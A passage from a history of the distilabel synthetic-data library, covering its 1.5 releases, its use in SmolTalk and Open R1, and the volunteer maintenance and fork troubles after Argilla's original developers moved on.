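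The other main feature was image support. Users could generate images from text through OpenAI's DALL-E or Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints, and could include an image in a prompt to a language model. That would allow a pipeline in which one model describes a photograph and another grades the description. The team had tested image inputs only with OpenAI and Inference Endpoints, and planned to add vLLM in later releases. The notes for the next three versions don't mention image inputs for vLLM, so the promised full multimodal support was of little use to people running their own vision models locally.

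Version 1.5.0 also began to reduce the extra code that simple jobs had needed since the rewrite. It added a ready-made pipeline that users could create and run in two lines of code to generate instructions and answers with default settings.

The release notes also list six new human contributors, which gives some idea of whether the rewrite had made it easier for outsiders to contribute. Two added features, and the others made small fixes or improved the documentation. Argilla's own developers still wrote most of the code, so the library depended on Hugging Face continuing to give them time to work on it.

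### SmolTalk, an app without code, and Open R1

The best-documented use of distilabel in this period is SmolTalk, the dataset used to train SmolLM2 to follow instructions. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *SmolLM2* that the model did well before instruction tuning but fell behind its rivals after training on public instruction datasets. They therefore made four new datasets with distilabel and combined them with existing ones. Gabriel Martín, who had worked on Notus and published most of the distilabel releases, was a lead contributor to the paper.

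| New dataset | Writing model | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MagPie-Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | 1 million conversations |
| Smol-Constraint | Qwen2.5 72B | 36,000 instructions with answers |
| Smol-Summarization | Qwen2.5 72B | about 1 million summaries |
| Smol-Rewrite | Qwen2.5 72B | about 600,000 rewritten texts |

For MagPie-Ultra, the team used the Magpie method to generate three-turn conversations. They added system prompts, which are general instructions to the model, to balance the topics better. Smaller models then filtered out poor or unsafe instructions, a reward model scored the conversations, and an embedding model found near-duplicates. Distilabel had gained support for most of these tasks since the 1.0 release.

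The team needed source texts to summarize and rewrite, so they had Qwen2.5 write emails, tweets, LinkedIn posts and notes from the points of view of many invented people. Some of these personas came from FinePersonas, a collection that Argilla had published. A model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself, and using a new persona each time is an easy way to prevent that.

To build Smol-Constraint, the researchers generated 550,000 instructions with detailed requirements, such as a limit on length. They removed contradictory instructions and wrong answers, which left 56,300. They then deleted everything that shared a run of ten words with IFEval, a test of how well models follow such requirements. The final set had 36,000 instructions, about one in 15 of those generated.

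The finished SmolLM2 scored 56.7 on IFEval, compared with 47.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 53.5 for Llama 3.2 1B. This is good evidence that the data worked, but IFEval favours SmolLM2 because the team modelled Smol-Constraint on it. Deleting the wording the two share still leaves the same types of requirement in both. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, SmolLM2 scored 48.8 and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 63.3.

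For the last stage of training, Ben Allal and colleagues used DPO and tried several preference datasets, including versions of Capybara and Orca. UltraFeedback, which had inspired distilabel, gave the most consistent improvement. The Capybara and Orca sets were probably Argilla's, since the original Capybara has no preference pairs. If so, Argilla's engineers had helped to test their own early datasets against UltraFeedback.

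The Synthetic Data Generator was for people who don't program. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Synthetic Data Generator* (2024), published on 16 December, presents it as a free web app that runs on distilabel. The user describes the data they want in ordinary language, and the app builds the dataset. It was the clearest result of the promise to help the community make datasets, and it needed neither an Argilla server nor a paid OpenAI account. The app's simplicity also makes it easy to skip checking the data, and a user who has never seen the pipeline is less likely to notice that the judge's scores are too high.

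In January 2025 Hugging Face started *Open R1*, a project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The project's script for generating data uses distilabel. In a small example that runs on a single GPU, a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 attempts ten mathematics problems four times each. Several attempts are useful because a program can compare each final answer with the known solution and keep only the correct ones.

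The team ran the full R1 model on two machines with eight GPUs each. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes that eight of the GPUs hold, so one machine was not enough. The installation for this job includes distilabel's Ray support. Hugging Face later released datasets of 220,000 and 350,000 R1 solutions, but it is unclear from the project page whether the distilabel script produced them.

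Open R1 requires distilabel 1.5.2 or newer. Versions 1.5.1 and 1.5.2 mostly fixed problems with structured output, image handling and support for Apple computers. Version 1.5.3, released on 28 January 2025, corrected a typo, stopped image checks from failing for users without the Pillow image package, and fixed a bug that could freeze a pipeline when a step had several replicas.

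## Maintenance after the original authors moved on, 2025 to 2026

Version 1.5.3, a small set of fixes that Argilla's developers released in January 2025, was still the latest version of distilabel on PyPI in November 2026. By then the developers had moved to other projects and a few volunteers had taken over the repository. The volunteers got the code building again and worked on new features, but they had not published a numbered version.

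### Two notices in the README

Old copies of the repository's README help to date the change of maintainers. The copy in Ecosyste.ms' *argilla-io/distilabel*, from 11 April 2025, contains no warning.

LightOn, an AI company in Paris, forked the distilabel repository on 6 May 2025 and last changed its copy on 19 August, according to Ecosyste.ms. The fork's README opens with a notice from Argilla that the original authors "have moved on to other projects" and plan no new features, bug fixes or updates. Argilla asks anyone who wants to become a maintainer to open an issue. Argilla therefore posted the notice between 11 April and 19 August, and probably by 6 May, because a fork starts with the original repository's README as it is that day.

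According to a later version of Argilla's README, a group of community members had joined as collaborators and were "actively working towards the next release". In the meantime, users could find the latest fixes on the `develop` branch. The notice doesn't name the collaborators or give a release date.

The new notice probably went up around September 2025. Exceeds AI, a service that writes machine summaries of programmers' work, lists one change to distilabel that month, a README edit that clarified a "critical notice". The repository's star counts are consistent with that date. SourcePulse's *distilabel by argilla-io*, another machine summary, repeats the old notice at 2,829 stars, while the copy with the new notice has 2,862. The repository had 2,625 stars in April and 2,970 in December, so it must have passed both figures in the summer or autumn.

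### How much depended on a few people

Ecosyste.ms also keeps a table of everyone who had contributed code to Argilla's repository. The table dates from about the middle of 2025, so it mostly describes the original team's work:

| Account | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Martín | 239 | 31% |
| Agustín Piqueres | 202 | 26% |
| Álvaro Bartolomé | 149 | 19% |
| David Berenstein | 54 | 7% |
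| Daniel Vila Suero | 51 | 7% |
| 32 other accounts | 82 | 11% |

The top three accounts made 590 of the 777 commits, or 76%. A commit is a saved set of changes, which can be anything from a corrected typo to a new feature, so these shares are only a rough guide to who did the work. Still, it is clear enough that a few accounts did much of it, since 22 of the 37 made only one commit each.

The same five people had also opened 290 of the 395 issues (public bug reports and feature requests), evidently to plan their own work. When they left, distilabel lost the people who decided what to fix and made the fixes.

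At least some of the original authors stayed at Hugging Face and changed projects. An Exceeds AI profile that matches Martín's work lists no distilabel work after January 2025, when the developer was also writing the data-generation code for Open R1. In March the developer added the pipelines for SmolTalk's constraint, rewriting and summarization data to the SmolLM repository. Berenstein was promoting a course on AI agents that month, according to the activity feed of Hugging Face's *distilabel-internal-testing*. The README edit is listed on the profile of a developer called Francisco, presumably Argilla's co-founder Francisco Aranda. Most of his other listed work from April to July 2025 was on AI Sheets, a spreadsheet-style app for building datasets with models.

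### The volunteers

The easiest volunteer to trace is the user dameikle, who submitted repairs around May 2025 to the build, the automated process that assembles and tests the package. CodSpeed, a service that measures whether a code change slows a program down, lists these repairs as merged into the develop branch under the title *Fixes to restore build on develop*. This was a sensible place to start because a broken build makes it hard to tell whether a new change works.

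CodSpeed also marked the repairs as a failure because a caching test took 672 milliseconds instead of 558. This result means little because the same test had taken 524 milliseconds in one CodSpeed run and 1.6 seconds in another during a routine update by a bot earlier that year.

By about September, dameikle had opened 22 pull requests, or proposed changes, as many as Vila Suero had in the project's whole history. Other people sent in changes too. The list on CodSpeed from this period includes:

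- a connection to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies
- structured output for MLX, Apple's library for running models on its own computers
- build fixes for vLLM and Outlines
- a more robust way for the quality scorer, one of the tasks taken from DEITA, to read the judge's scores
- a seed setting for OpenAI models, which makes their answers easier to repeat
- two changes that keep passwords and access tokens out of saved pipeline files

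The last item matters most to people still using version 1.5.3. Because distilabel uploads the pipeline file with the dataset, a token in that file could end up on a public page. The titles of the two changes don't show that this has happened, but it is safer for users of that release to check the file for tokens before sharing a dataset.

It is less clear how much of this work the volunteers merged. CodSpeed's *Compare Runs*, a log from autumn 2025, shows pushes to the develop branch alternating with tests of the MLX, OpenRouter and quality-scorer changes, which would be consistent with someone merging the changes one at a time. But CodSpeed's *Branches performance*, from about the same time, still lists all three among the pull requests, so some may have remained open.

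All four pushes to the develop branch in the log came from dameikle. The README describes a group, and others certainly wrote code, but dameikle seems to have accepted most of it. If so, the project depends even more on a single developer than it did under Argilla.

Users who want the newer code can install the develop branch from GitHub. The branch changes without new version numbers, so two people who install it a month apart may get different code. Recording the exact commit used to build a dataset lets others repeat the run with the same code.

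### Signs of life in late 2026

Three directories that copy figures from GitHub show how the repository has changed since the original team stopped. The readings in the table come from Ecosyste.ms, Good First Issue's *argilla-io/distilabel* and the software directory Enterprise DNA:

| | April 2025 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 2,625 | 2,970 | 3,456 |
| Forks | 190 | 222 | 264 |
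| Open issues | 97 | 94 | 85 |
| Last push | 7 April | 8 December | 3 days before the reading |

A bot may have made the recent push. An automatic service called pre-commit proposes updates to the tools that check distilabel's code style. GitHub normally counts a push to any branch, so the bot can update the last-push date without changing the code that users install. Both 7 April and 8 December 2025 were Mondays, which would fit a scheduled weekly job. SourcePulse's undated summary likewise shows a commit five days earlier but no new issues or pull requests in the past 30 days.

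Enterprise DNA's listing, which no one there has reviewed, gives distilabel a health score of 56 out of 100, but the score has little to do with maintenance. The project gets all 30 points for recent activity because of that push, and all 15 points for having a maintainer because an organization owns the repository, although that organization is Argilla, whose team has moved on. It gets no points for releases or replies to issues, so its total is 45 of the 80 points that apply, or 56%.

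The figure of zero replies is more informative. People who opened an issue waited a median of 37 days for a first answer. In the year to about September 2025, issues were closed after 20 days on average, according to Ecosyste.ms. These are different measures, and the earlier one includes many issues that Argilla's staff opened and closed themselves. Even so, a user whose pipeline freezes in late 2026 will probably have to fix it without help.

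The number of stars gives almost no indication of how many people use the library, because a star is a bookmark that people rarely remove when they stop using the software. The count would keep rising as long as new visitors found the page, and it rose by 223 between July and November 2026 without a release.

Download figures come closer to measuring use, but they also count automated installs. The Python package tracker pepy.tech recorded 10,583 downloads of distilabel over 30 days in November 2026, and 306,879 in total. These totals include downloads from continuous integration, in which a server tests a program after every change. The server often starts from a clean machine and reinstalls every package, so one project can generate thousands of downloads.

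The breakdown by version suggests that automated systems account for many of the downloads. In the latest quarter, 55% were of version 1.5.3, the newest release, and 34% were of version 1.4.1, from October 2024. No other version reached 2%. A few automated systems set to install 1.4.1 are a more likely explanation than thousands of people independently choosing the same outdated version. A single server that installs the package every ten minutes would account for about 13,000 downloads in 90 days, and pepy.tech counted 15,500 downloads of 1.4.1.

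So distilabel still has users, probably far fewer than 10,000 a month, and nobody can work out the real number from these figures.

### What LightOn's developer ran into

The README of LightOn's fork contains a rare detailed account of building on distilabel after the original team had left. It was written by a developer who adapted the library to write questions and answers about pages of documents. The account covers one team with an unusually complicated setup, so other users may never see some of the problems it describes.

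The developer was replacing an in-house tool that could only produce questions and answers, and preferred distilabel because it could handle any kind of output and combine steps freely. A new pipeline needed only two files. Distilabel could also run several copies of a model, or split one model across several GPUs, through a settings file. Users of the old tool had to divide the data by hand before a run and rejoin it afterwards. The developer also liked distilabel's ready-made tasks, such as Evol-Instruct, and the cache that let an interrupted run continue.

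That cache was one of the main sources of trouble. To resume a run, distilabel rebuilds the whole pipeline from a saved file, then fills in whatever the file omits, such as passwords, from the current script. LightOn's pipeline used a routing function to choose a model for each batch, but the rebuilt pipeline had lost the link between that function and its step, so the run could not resume. The developer fixed this by adding one line to distilabel's code.

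Another resumed run hung. The developer had stopped the original run with a debugger, which killed the program before it could save its current batch. After the restart, the first step had no data to pass on, so the rest of the pipeline kept waiting. The notes contain no reliable fix, only a suggestion to edit the cache by hand if the lost work was expensive.

Pipelines could also hang during a normal run. The notes describe three cases:

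| What happened | Why the pipeline hung | LightOn's patch |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removed every row in a batch | The next step could not handle an empty batch | A special case for empty batches |
| A group of steps ended with a step that had several copies | One copy finished, but the others never got the signal to stop | A stop signal to all copies |
| A routing function sent no batches to one group of steps | The group never loaded properly, and later steps waited for it | A fix for groups without batches |

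The empty batch is the most worrying case because it could affect a simple pipeline. If a user asks for answers in JSON but gives the model the wrong instructions, all 50 replies in a batch could fail the format check, and the filter would drop them. The pipeline may then stop without explanation, instead of returning the error or empty dataset the user would expect. The developer was unsure whether the patch had side effects.

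The second case resembles a bug that Argilla had fixed in version 1.5.3, more than three months before LightOn created its fork. Presumably the fix didn't cover pipelines that load their steps in groups. Each step runs in its own process, and the processes have to coordinate when to start and stop. The developer called distilabel "a large and complex system" and admitted not fully understanding how it routes batches.

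The developer eventually added a time limit. If no finished batch arrives within a set period, the pipeline shuts down cleanly and keeps the data it has. This doesn't fix the underlying problem, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who needs a dataset and can't ask the original authors for help.

LightOn also built a finer cache that saves the result of each batch and reuses it only for a batch with exactly the same rows. If a second run drops one row near the start, every later batch shifts by one row and no longer matches a saved one. The developer therefore added another cache for individual model calls. With both caches, the pipeline can process a shifted batch without generating new answers, though it still has to start the model.

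Despite these problems, distilabel was still usable. According to the notes, one job had 16 million rows, and the final step of writing and checking its files took about ten minutes. But LightOn had a programmer who could spend weeks working in the library's code. A smaller team might have given up the first time the library hung, or chosen a tool whose developers were still answering questions.

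SourcePulse lists Meta's synthetic-data-kit, a command-line program for making fine-tuning data, as a project similar to distilabel. At the time, it was four months old and had about 1,000 stars. NVIDIA has published a guide to building a synthetic-data and distillation pipeline with open-source tools, which it presents as "production-ready" and safe to use under the models' licences. The company is promoting its own approach, so the claim of production readiness is worth testing on a team's own data. The guide also addresses whether a model's licence allows users to train another model on its answers, a question distilabel leaves to them.
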